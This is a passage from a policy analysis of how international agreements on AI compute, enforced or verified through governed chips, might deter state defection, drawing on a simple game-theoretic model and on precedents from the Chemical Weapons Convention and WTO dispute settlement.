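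The model gives the present balance of power under the agreement a value of 1. The value of winning is *U(W)*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. *P(doom)* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *P(W|D)* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Defection does not pay when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The speed of detection affects the last of these quantities, the defector's chance of winning. That chance stays close to one half if the other bloc notices almost at once, but it is much higher if the defector can build up a long lead in secret.

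Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the first defector has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Without any risk of catastrophe, defection would be worth 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125, slightly more than the 1 that the bloc already has. Once the risk exceeds about 11 per cent, defection is worth less than 1, so the bloc has a reason not to defect even without a veto, sanction or fine.

The threat to abandon the agreement is also fairly credible. Unlike sanctions on a large trading partner, which harm the economy of the government that imposes them, ending its own restraint after a rival has cheated protects a government's position. The threat is less credible if the violation is small, because a government that fears a catastrophe may overlook some tampering rather than restart the race.

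This shows that, at least in principle, a state can lose by defecting even if no one punishes it. Whether that loss would deter the United States or China depends on their leaders' own estimates. The table applies the model's condition to other values and gives the risk of catastrophe above which a state no longer gains by defecting.

| Value of winning, with the status quo at 1 | First defector has a 50% chance of winning | 75% chance | 90% chance |
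|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Defection never pays | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | Any risk above zero | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 89% |

Whether detection deters a state depends heavily on how much the state values winning. A state content with its present position would put that value near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to how much it gained would put it between 2 and 10. Aarne and Petrie regard 1.5 as a reasonable compromise. They acknowledge that at 2 or above defection becomes "extremely tempting" unless the risk of catastrophe is also high. Their figure may describe a cautious government well enough, but the agreement fails if either bloc has a leader who wants victory much more than that.

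Leaders may also doubt the risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie assume it is at least 10 per cent. They base this partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, and that it should include lesser disasters. But deterrence depends on how high leaders believe the risk is. If winning is worth 1.5, the agreement holds only if the defector's chance of winning stays below 70 per cent when the leader believes the risk is 5 per cent, or below 67 per cent when the leader believes there is none.

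The appendix to their study correctly finds that, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only up to a 74 per cent chance of winning. The main text suggests that it could hold at 75 per cent, but defection is then worth 1.0125, slightly more than compliance.

The appendix contains a larger mistake. It states that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's head start, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/*U(W)*, but the model's own condition gives 1 − 1/*U(W)*. If *U(W)*, the value of winning, is 3, the risk would have to exceed 67 per cent, not 33 per cent. The mistake doesn't affect the main example, but it makes agreements look more stable than they are when leaders value winning highly.

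Some of the assumptions also make the model more stable. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than die with everyone else. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the risk needed to prevent defection in the main example would rise from 11 to about 17 per cent. They also admit that a defector with a very long lead could slow down to make its AI safer, but in the model the lead has no effect on the risk of catastrophe.

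It also assumes that any defection is total and that the agreement ends as soon as the other side detects one. But a state might refuse a single inspection, or secretly study how to defeat the chips without using what it learned. The other side might accept temporary, more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. That would preserve the agreement after a minor violation, but a state that expected such leniency might be more willing to commit one.

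An agreement would deter defection more strongly if it gave its members something they valued. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the bloc that is behind in AI could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. Concessions could also discourage the leader from defecting later, if they would end with the agreement. In the main example, concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2 would remove any expected gain from defecting, even if the leader saw no risk of catastrophe.

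The threat that an agreement will collapse doesn't deter a state that no longer values the agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. As Trachtenberg recounts, two US administrations told Russia that they knew it was developing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, accused the United States of violations and kept deploying the missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Russia may have doubted that the United States would leave, but it may also have thought the missile was worth more than the treaty.

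### Why chips that report may be safer than chips that enforce

Governed chips could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips report how their owners use them, and governments decide how to respond to violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work. New rules take effect only if all or most of a group of approvers, usually states, have signed them cryptographically.

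Chips that enforce the rules seem likely to make the more stable agreement. No government could rewrite the rules alone, so none could suddenly abandon the agreement. A state able to make its own chips could still leave by producing ungoverned ones, but this would take time, and other states could react.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless consider verification-based agreements more stable. If one bloc breaks such an agreement, the other can respond as soon as it finds out, because nothing in its own chips prevents it. But when chips enforce the rules and one bloc secretly learns to defeat them, those rules still restrict the other bloc's chips. The violator's lead grows while the victim tries to unlock its own chips or persuade the approvers to change the rules, and the violator may itself be an approver that can withhold its signature.

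In the model, this raises the first defector's chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 60 per cent under a verification-based agreement, where the other side can quickly detect defection and respond, and 90 per cent under enforced rules, where the other side's chips are locked. If winning is worth 1.5, defection is never worthwhile under the verification-based agreement. Under enforced rules, it is worthwhile unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 26 per cent. The percentages are illustrative, but the victim really would be less free to respond under enforced rules.

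The violator's advantage will grow slowly if it has to tamper with each chip by hand, but a flaw in the chips' software might let it remove the restrictions on a very large number at once. Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

Under a verification-based agreement, each side would keep a large stock of computing power that it could turn to forbidden work at any time, so the end of the agreement could start an exceptionally fast and reckless race. In the model, a more dangerous race makes defection less attractive and the agreement more stable. This reasoning is sound if both governments understand the danger, but if one underestimates it, the same stock of computing power makes its mistake much more harmful.

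The two approaches can be combined. Chips could block the training of the most dangerous kinds of model, and governments could verify safety tests for the rest. Some limits would be hard to enforce automatically, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on how someone uses the result.

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which enforced rules would be the more stable choice. If a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the rules for a few hours, its rival would not have time to respond even if it detected the violation immediately. In April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible. If it became plausible, the chips would have to prevent the violation, because threatening to abandon the agreement afterwards would not deter anyone.

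## Loss of votes and standing in a treaty body: chemical weapons

When a great power violates a treaty, the other parties can keep the treaty and take away the violator's vote or its seat on the body that runs it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence of how far they would go. No member has a veto, Russia and the United States both missed the deadline for destroying their stockpiles, and many governments accuse Russia of having used chemical weapons since.

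The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and each has one vote at the yearly Conference of the States Parties. The Conference elects 41 members to an Executive Council, which deals with suspected violations between sessions. The inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat, a permanent staff led by a Director-General.

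### From suspicion to suspension

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, which is due within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the member that asked can request that the Council press for a better one, have experts examine the evidence, or hold a special session.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The accused government may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it has to let the inspectors in. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

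No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, although on paper the right to do so gives members strong leverage over a great power. Governments probably feared that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them and prompt a request in return. If an AI agreement relied on challenge inspections, governments might likewise not dare to request one in the United States or China.

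The convention is vague about who decides whether a state has broken it. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do so. Trapp, a chemist who worked at the OPCW for thirteen years, infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. No single member has a veto, but fourteen can block a finding by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

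*Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Conference restrict or suspend a state's rights and privileges if the state ignores a Council request to correct a violation by a set date. The restriction or suspension lasts until the state complies. When a banned activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference can also recommend collective measures to its members. It refers the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

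The Conference must first spend 24 hours seeking consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. They cannot expel a party, because under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention a party "shall not be deprived of its membership". This limit is sensible because expulsion would free a violator from inspections.

### How Syria lost its vote

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and promised to give up its chemical weapons. More chemical attacks followed, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions over them. Later that year, Russian vetoes ended the work of a joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible.

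The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explained, it had no mandate to attribute responsibility. In June 2018 the United Kingdom called a special session of the Conference, which voted by 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Russia voted against the decision but had no veto. The decision also allowed the Secretariat to help other members identify the perpetrators of attacks on their territory, if they asked.

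The new investigators reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare all its remaining weapons and resolve nineteen open questions about its earlier declarations, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the Conference voted to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. An agency report carried by SpaceWar gives the result as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among the countries that voted against.

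The suspension did not bring Syria into compliance. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. Syria complied only after the government changed, as Roberts would have expected.

But the vote showed that Russia could not protect an ally in The Hague as it had in New York. Trapp describes the harm to the organisation, which had handled most problems quietly and cooperatively until attacks in Syria and the poisoning in Salisbury split it. Some members disputed whether it could lawfully attribute attacks at all.

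### The accusations against Russia

Governments have accused Russia of using chemical weapons in four settings. In each of them the OPCW has established less than the accusers allege.

In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after coming into contact with the same poison. Britain identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russian military intelligence. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Russia denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation, but the OPCW's Executive Council voted down the proposal.

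More than twenty countries together expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and Russia expelled a similar number in return. These governments did not need a finding or permission from the OPCW. The attack also helped Britain win support for the 2018 vote on attribution, although most of the powers granted by that vote concerned Syria.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. He was soon moved to a hospital in Berlin, and German doctors and military scientists concluded that he had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent. At Germany's request the OPCW took its own samples, and its laboratories also found a Novichok-type agent, but it again did not name a culprit. Russia denied that anyone had poisoned him. The European Union, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on Russian officials.

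In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used the OPCW's clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning. According to The Trench's *OPCW*, a disarmament blog's account of that year's Conference, 55 members also issued a joint statement about it. Russia answered the questions with more than 200 pages. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank that advocates a hard line against Russia, dismisses the answers as denials and misinformation in *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), and calls the request itself meaningless. That criticism of the request seems too harsh, because under the convention, states are supposed to begin by asking for an explanation. But the accusers could then have requested an expert group or a challenge inspection on Russian territory, and they requested neither.

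Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. In November 2026 Britain told the Conference that he had "highly likely" been killed with epibatidine, a poison first found in the skin of a South American frog. The claim appears in the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, which oversees the convention in Britain. The British delegation cited no OPCW finding, so the claim remains an allegation by governments, unlike the identification of the poison used in 2020.

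The accusations about Ukraine mostly concern riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a method of warfare. Ukraine had reported more than 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals by late 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025). Dutch and German intelligence services had concluded that the use was escalating. The OPCW's Secretariat had confirmed CS in samples from several incidents, which does not establish who released it. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

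Ukraine published a national investigation in November 2026 that blamed Russia. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero text, the Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methods met its own standards. That confirmation was not a finding against Russia, and Britain evidently understood this, since it asked members to support the "necessary next step" of having the OPCW identify those responsible.

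Sanctions continued outside the OPCW. By late 2025, the European Union's chemical weapons sanctions, which can apply to people of any nationality, covered 25 individuals and six companies, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The sanctions froze their assets and barred the individuals from entering the EU.

### Russia's seat on the Executive Council

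Russia's clearest penalty inside the OPCW was losing its seat on the Executive Council. It had always held one until November 2023, when the Conference elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania to the three open Eastern European seats. Russia received 65 votes, one short of the 66 it needed. It stood again in each of the next three years and lost each time.

| Election | Seats open | Votes for Russia | Votes for the winners |
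|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 65 | At least 66 each |
| 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 3 | 51 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 |
| 2026 | 2 | 46 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 |

The figures for Russia come from TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, and Censor.NET reports the winners' totals for 2025. Russia's support was clearly falling, but the ballot was secret, so it is unclear whether members voted as they did because of chemical weapons, the invasion of Ukraine, or a bargain over some other post.

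After the vote on 24 November 2026, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that members could not choose freely and that this broke both the convention and the rules of procedure, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board* (2026). He also complained of an "unfair voting formula" that had forced Russia and its friends to vote for its rivals, TASS (2026) reported separately. If each ballot had to name two of the three candidates for the two seats, Russia's supporters would have had to vote for at least one rival.

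The formula cannot be the reason Russia failed to win the seat. Even if all 46 states that voted for Russia had to vote for Estonia too, Estonia would still have had 65 votes without them, well ahead of Russia.

Russia has a better argument in the text of Article VIII. Eastern Europe gets five seats, and one of them should go, "as a rule", to the state in the region with the most significant chemical industry, which is very probably Russia. The states of the region also designate their own members. But "as a rule" allows exceptions, the region must also consider other factors, and the Conference has the power to elect members. In 2025, according to the UK government, the overwhelming majority of the Eastern European group did not support Russia's candidacy. The defeats therefore look lawful, though contrary to what the negotiators expected.

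By the same reasoning, a treaty on governed chips might well reserve council seats for the largest chip producers. If it allowed no exceptions to those reserved seats, nobody could vote the states best able to cheat off the council.

Russia lost a say in some important decisions. According to the OPCW's web page *Executive Council*, the Council takes measures in cases of noncompliance, recommends a new Director-General and prepares the budget. A state without a seat cannot vote on any of these, or count towards the fourteen members needed to block a decision or the 31 needed to stop a challenge inspection.

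Russia kept its membership and its vote in the Conference. It can still question other members, demand challenge inspections and take part in a special session about its own conduct. It also keeps its influence wherever the OPCW works by consensus. In May 2023, Russia and a few partners stopped a five-yearly review conference from adopting a final document, which any one member could block.

The seat seems to matter to the Russian government. FDD reports, citing an official close to the OPCW, that in March 2023 Russia offered to vote for a Romanian chairman in return for keeping its place on the Council. One anonymous official is weak evidence, but Russia's four candidacies in a row also suggest that it values the seat. There is no sign that the defeats changed Russia's behaviour in Ukraine, where reports of chemical use kept accumulating after 2023.

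Losing a vote could hurt more under a treaty on governed chips. If the violator was one of the countries that approve the chips' rules, suspension could take away its control over hardware in other countries. It would lose nothing comparable if the chips only sent reports to inspectors.

### Whether members could suspend Russia

FDD urged members to treat Russia as they had treated Syria, with a 90-day deadline followed by suspension. As of November 2026, members had not done so, and Russia could still stand for election. FDD says this was because the United States and its allies feared defections in a vote on a measure aimed directly at Russia.

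The election results suggest that this fear was reasonable. Abstentions do not normally count as votes, so a two-thirds majority in the Conference requires two votes in favour for every vote against. If the 65 states that supported Russia in 2023 had all opposed its suspension, 130 others would have had to vote for it. With 46 opponents, the number falls to 92. The three candidates in 2026 received 274 votes in total, which is what 137 ballots with two names each would produce. If 46 of those 137 states had voted against suspending Russia and the other 91 in favour, the motion would have failed by one vote.

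A real vote on suspension would differ because it would be public and members could abstain. Some states that help Russia in a secret ballot might not defend it openly. Others might elect Poland to a council without wanting to punish Russia. Many governments prefer to stay out of such disputes. When the Conference recommended limits on chemical exports to Syria in late 2023, only ten members voted against but 45 abstained, the most in any recorded OPCW vote. Abstentions would make a suspension easier to pass in the Conference but harder in the Council, where the required majority is two-thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

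Fear of Russian retaliation inside the OPCW may be exaggerated. FDD points out that Russia forced fewer votes after Syria's suspension than before it. But FDD also suggests that Russia may just have been trying to keep its own seat, and a suspended Russia would no longer have that reason to cooperate.

### The American stockpile and American inspections

The United States has also broken the convention, but by missing the deadline for destroying its chemical weapons. Members that declared such weapons had to destroy them by April 2007, or by April 2012 at the latest if they obtained extensions. By then the United States had destroyed about nine-tenths of its stockpile, and Russia less than two-thirds. The delays had ordinary causes, including cost and, in the United States, local opposition to burning nerve agents.

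The convention allowed no further extension, so Russia and the United States were going to be in breach. In December 2011, before the deadline passed, the Conference let late states continue destroying their weapons under inspection, with their own target dates and extra reporting, and did not declare them noncompliant. Only Iran voted against. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States in July 2023, eleven years late.

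This was lenient, but a penalty would probably have added little, because both governments admitted the delay, paid for the work and let inspectors watch it. The same leniency would not be safe with a state that was secretly tampering with its chips, because the arrangement depended on the late states being open about what they still had.

American limits on inspection are more troubling. The 1998 law carrying out the convention lets the President refuse an inspection of any site in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security interests. Article IX contains no such exception. The law also forbids sending samples collected in the country to laboratories abroad, although the OPCW relies on accredited laboratories in several countries so that no state has to trust another's analysis.

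No challenge inspection has tested the President's power to refuse one, and the OPCW has imposed no penalty on the United States for claiming that power. A state could pass a similar law about governed chips. If inspectors suspected that someone had altered a chip, they might need to take it apart in a specialised laboratory. If the law banned them from taking it out of the country, they would have to rely on equipment they could carry or on a laboratory chosen by the state under suspicion.

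Trapp notes that the United States had earlier been late both in passing this law and in declaring its chemical industry sites to the OPCW. Many other members were late too, and almost a third of first declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. The OPCW avoided the word "noncompliance" for such failures and offered help instead.

### The removal of José Bustani

A great power can also put pressure on the people who run the inspections. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and its members unanimously reappointed him in 2000. Two years later the United States, the largest contributor to the OPCW's budget, accused him of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and complicated the American case for war.

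In April 2002 a special session of the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. He appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. It held that member states may not end a Director-General's fixed term whenever they lose confidence in him.

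The OPCW had to pay, so the cost fell on all its members. The United States suffered no penalty for leading the campaign, and another Director-General was in office by the time of the ruling. The absence of a veto did not help Bustani either. A great power cannot block a decision on its own under the OPCW's voting rules, but it can still assemble a majority for one. Nearly half of the members who took part in the vote abstained.

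### Unpaid contributions

By late 2026 the OPCW was short of money, largely because of US arrears. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She did not name the United States, but told staff that the "largest payer" had not paid in full.

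An American weapons expert, Greg Koblentz, said that by October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If so, it still owed €13.6 million, roughly two-thirds of the total shortfall, which TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) puts at about €20 million. The names of the other debtors are not public.

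The State Department would not discuss specific payments. A spokesman said it cared about both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). The article also links the arrears to the Trump administration's wider cuts in funding for international organisations. Nothing suggests that the United States was withholding money to escape an inspection.

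The effects on inspection may be much the same. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, about five weeks of its normal spending. Dallafior ordered a pause in operational activities from 1 December, possibly including work on the chemical weapons newly discovered in Syria. She warned that planned operations would stop on 1 January if the overdue money did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

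Under the convention, a member that doesn't pay loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years. For the United States that would be around €34 million at the 2026 rate, so with a debt of €13.6 million it would keep its vote unless it also had large older debts. Inspectors can therefore run out of money long before the largest contributor loses any rights. A treaty on governed chips could reduce this risk by collecting several years of contributions in advance, while its most powerful members were still eager for the treaty.

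### Scale and identity

The OPCW's members suspended Syria, but they have never suspended Russia or the United States. This might be because members use the formal penalties after large violations and prefer consultation after small ones. Or the violator's identity might matter more, and the permanent members of the Security Council and their allies escape punishment whatever they do.

The scale of the attacks partly explains how members responded. Syria's attacks were repeated and deadly, and members followed the convention's procedure almost exactly. Members responded with questions and statements to the poisonings of Skripal and Navalny, which each had few victims.

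It does not explain the response to the alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, where the accusations involve thousands of incidents. Tear gas is much less lethal than sarin, so the number of incidents may exaggerate the scale, but years of use in a war are hard to call a minor lapse. The American and Russian stockpiles were also large, with each country still holding thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons when the final deadline passed.

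A state's identity explains these cases better, but great powers and their allies are not immune in a body without a veto. Syria lost its vote even though it was a close Russian ally and hosted Russian troops. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council, which is a mild penalty and the only one a great power has received so far in these cases.

The evidence against Syria and Russia also differs. OPCW investigators had formally named the Syrian air force before members suspended Syria. They have not named Russia in any of the four cases against it, which gives hesitant governments a respectable reason not to vote for punishment. Members may still be treating Russia differently because of who it is, since they have always had the right to demand inspections there and have chosen not to. If Ukraine obtains the attribution that Britain has called for, and it names Russia, members will lose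 that excuse. A vote on suspension would then be the first real test of whether a treaty body can punish a permanent member for a violation it has formally established.

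## Authorised trade retaliation: the United States and China at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has gone further against great powers than the OPCW has. It sets trade rules for 166 members, including all five countries with a veto on the Security Council. Its judges have repeatedly ruled that the United States and China broke those rules, and several governments have won the right to penalise the United States for failing to comply.

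The WTO can't impose fines, but when a government keeps an illegal tariff, the WTO can let an injured government raise its own tariffs enough to do about the same damage in return. Trade measures taken with this approval are called authorised retaliation. Members promise not to retaliate over a breach of the rules on their own judgement.

### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a government with a complaint must first ask for talks. If the talks fail, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, to set up a panel, usually of three independent experts. Citizens of the states in dispute may not sit on the panel unless both sides agree. The panel reports on whether the accused state has broken the rules. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which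 under the rules is a standing court of seven people, three of whom hear each case.

A state that loses has to bring its law or policy into line, and usually gets some time to do so. If the sides disagree about whether it has done enough, a panel decides, preferably the panel that heard the original case. If the loser misses its deadline and offers no acceptable compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. The loser may dispute the amount before arbitrators, who normally check that the retaliation is "equivalent" to the harm and whose decision is final.

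The winner should first try to retaliate in the sector where it suffered the harm. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it may retaliate under another agreement, for example by no longer protecting the loser's patents and copyrights. This helps a small country that buys too little from the loser for tariffs to hurt it.

| Step | Time limit in the rules | Can the accused state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
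| Talks | 60 days | No |
| Setting up a panel | Second meeting at which the request is on the agenda | It can delay it by one meeting |
| Report and any appeal | 9 months, or 12 with an appeal | No, if the Appellate Body is working |
| Time to comply | Normally at most 15 months | It can ask for more time, but an arbitrator may decide |
| Compliance review | 90 days | No |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days after the time to comply ends | It can contest the amount |
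| Retaliation | Until the loser complies or settles | Only by complying or settling |

Even if everyone kept to these limits, a complainant would have to wait more than two and a half years before it could retaliate.

A rule called reverse consensus prevents the loser from voting the case down. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. In a dispute, however, the Dispute Settlement Body must set up the panel, adopt its report and authorise retaliation unless every member present, including the winner, agrees not to. The loser therefore has less power than it would in the OPCW's Executive Council, where fourteen members can block a finding.

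In February 2026, China blocked the European Union's (EU) first request for a panel on the power of Chinese courts to set worldwide royalties for certain patents. When the EU repeated the request in March, China could have stopped it only if every member, including the EU, had agreed, according to ABC Color's *La OMC crea a petición de la UE un panel* (2026). The United States used its one permitted objection on 24 November 2026 to block Brazil's first request for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil can now get its panel by asking again.

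### Appeals to an empty court

The negotiators did not apply reverse consensus to the appointment of judges. Members of the Appellate Body, which makes the final rulings, serve four-year terms, and any WTO member can block a replacement. A state that cannot veto a ruling can therefore still shut down the Appellate Body by blocking replacements as terms expire.

The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017, and by 11 December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case. The Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can now prevent a binding ruling indefinitely by filing an appeal. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". It leaves the winning state with no ruling to enforce.

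According to IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, losing governments have generally appealed panel reports into the void rather than agreeing to accept them as final. The online encyclopaedia article *Appellate Body* cites a WTO count of 32 rulings appealed this way by April 2025, eleven of them in cases against the United States. The EU, one of the Appellate Body's most vocal defenders, also did this in November 2025, when it and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on steel duties. The EU had asked Indonesia to use an alternative procedure.

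That alternative is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. Nineteen WTO members announced it in April 2020. By the end of 2023 it had twenty-six members, including the EU and China but not the United States, according to the legal study *Appeals after the Appellate Body*. China has therefore given up the escape route in disputes with the EU, but China and the United States can still use it against each other.

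The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some other governments share parts of this complaint. But the United States has kept the Appellate Body empty under presidents of both parties, and in November 2026 it rejected, for the 102nd time, a proposal to start filling the vacancies, which Colombia had presented on behalf of 132 members. Talks on reform continue, including on whether to make panel reports final, but the WTO's General Council ended its October meeting without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

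### How the United States has responded to rulings

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Its list included products from states that would matter in the next presidential election, such as citrus fruit from Florida. Bush withdrew the tariffs in December, before the EU retaliated. The threat of retaliation was probably not the only reason, since he said the tariffs had served their purpose, and American companies that bought steel had also lobbied against them.

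The EU also won a long dispute over tax breaks for American exporters. In 2002 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate against about $4 billion of trade a year. It waited until March 2004, then put an extra 5 per cent duty on selected American goods and raised the rate by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax breaks that October but left transitional exemptions. It repealed most of those only in 2006, after the EU had won another ruling.

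Congress acted faster in a dispute over meat labels. American law required shops to state where an animal had been born, raised and slaughtered, which made it expensive for meat companies to buy Canadian and Mexican livestock. In December 2015 WTO arbitrators authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate against a combined total of about $1 billion of US trade a year. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork less than two weeks later.

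Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators gave it the right to retaliate, including against American intellectual property. Instead of ending the subsidies straight away, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and in 2014 it ended the dispute with a final payment of $300 million. Brazil benefited, but the United States had in effect paid to continue the breach for longer.

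Antigua and Barbuda got much less after complaining in 2003 that the United States illegally kept foreign companies out of online gambling. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion, but in 2007 arbitrators decided that it could withhold protection from American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. That figure is a limit on retaliation, not damages that the United States owes. More than ten years after the decision, Antigua had neither retaliated nor reached a settlement. Tariffs would have been even less useful, because the country has fewer than 100,000 people and tariffs would mostly have made its own imports more expensive.

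Other rulings have remained open. The United States lost a case about Japanese steel in 2001 and was still filing regular reports on it in April 2026, when it had reached addendum 269, according to *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative. It lost another case in 2000, over American bars and shops that play music without paying foreign copyright holders. The EU told the United States in February 2026 that it would like to resolve this "as soon as possible" (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026)). The EU also has an overdue case, on genetically modified crops. Public reporting evidently does little by itself when the other side isn't willing to retaliate.

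The more recent rulings concern policies that American governments regard as strategic. In 2018 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. WTO law lets a state protect its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations", and the panels found no such emergency. The Biden administration replied that the WTO had no authority to review national security decisions. It kept the tariffs and in January 2023 appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

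A panel had already ruled in September 2020 against other American duties, on some $250 billion of Chinese goods (Space War, *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs*, 2020). The US government called the WTO "completely inadequate" for holding China accountable (Space War, *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations*, 2020) and also appealed that ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case.

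In January 2026 China won another case, against American tax credits that favoured clean energy projects with domestic components. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, noted that the panel had rejected the American argument that the measures were necessary to protect public morals. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October 2026 (The Business Times, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, 2026). The United States instead appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body on 24 February, at the same meeting where it again blocked appointments to that body (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The appeal kept the October deadline from becoming binding.

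According to E&E News' *WTO sides with China in clean energy dispute against US*, China had also challenged the American tax credit for electric vehicles but dropped that claim after Congress abolished the credit in July 2025. Congress was undoing a policy of the previous administration, so it would be a mistake to count the repeal as a success for the WTO.

### China's record and "paper compliance"

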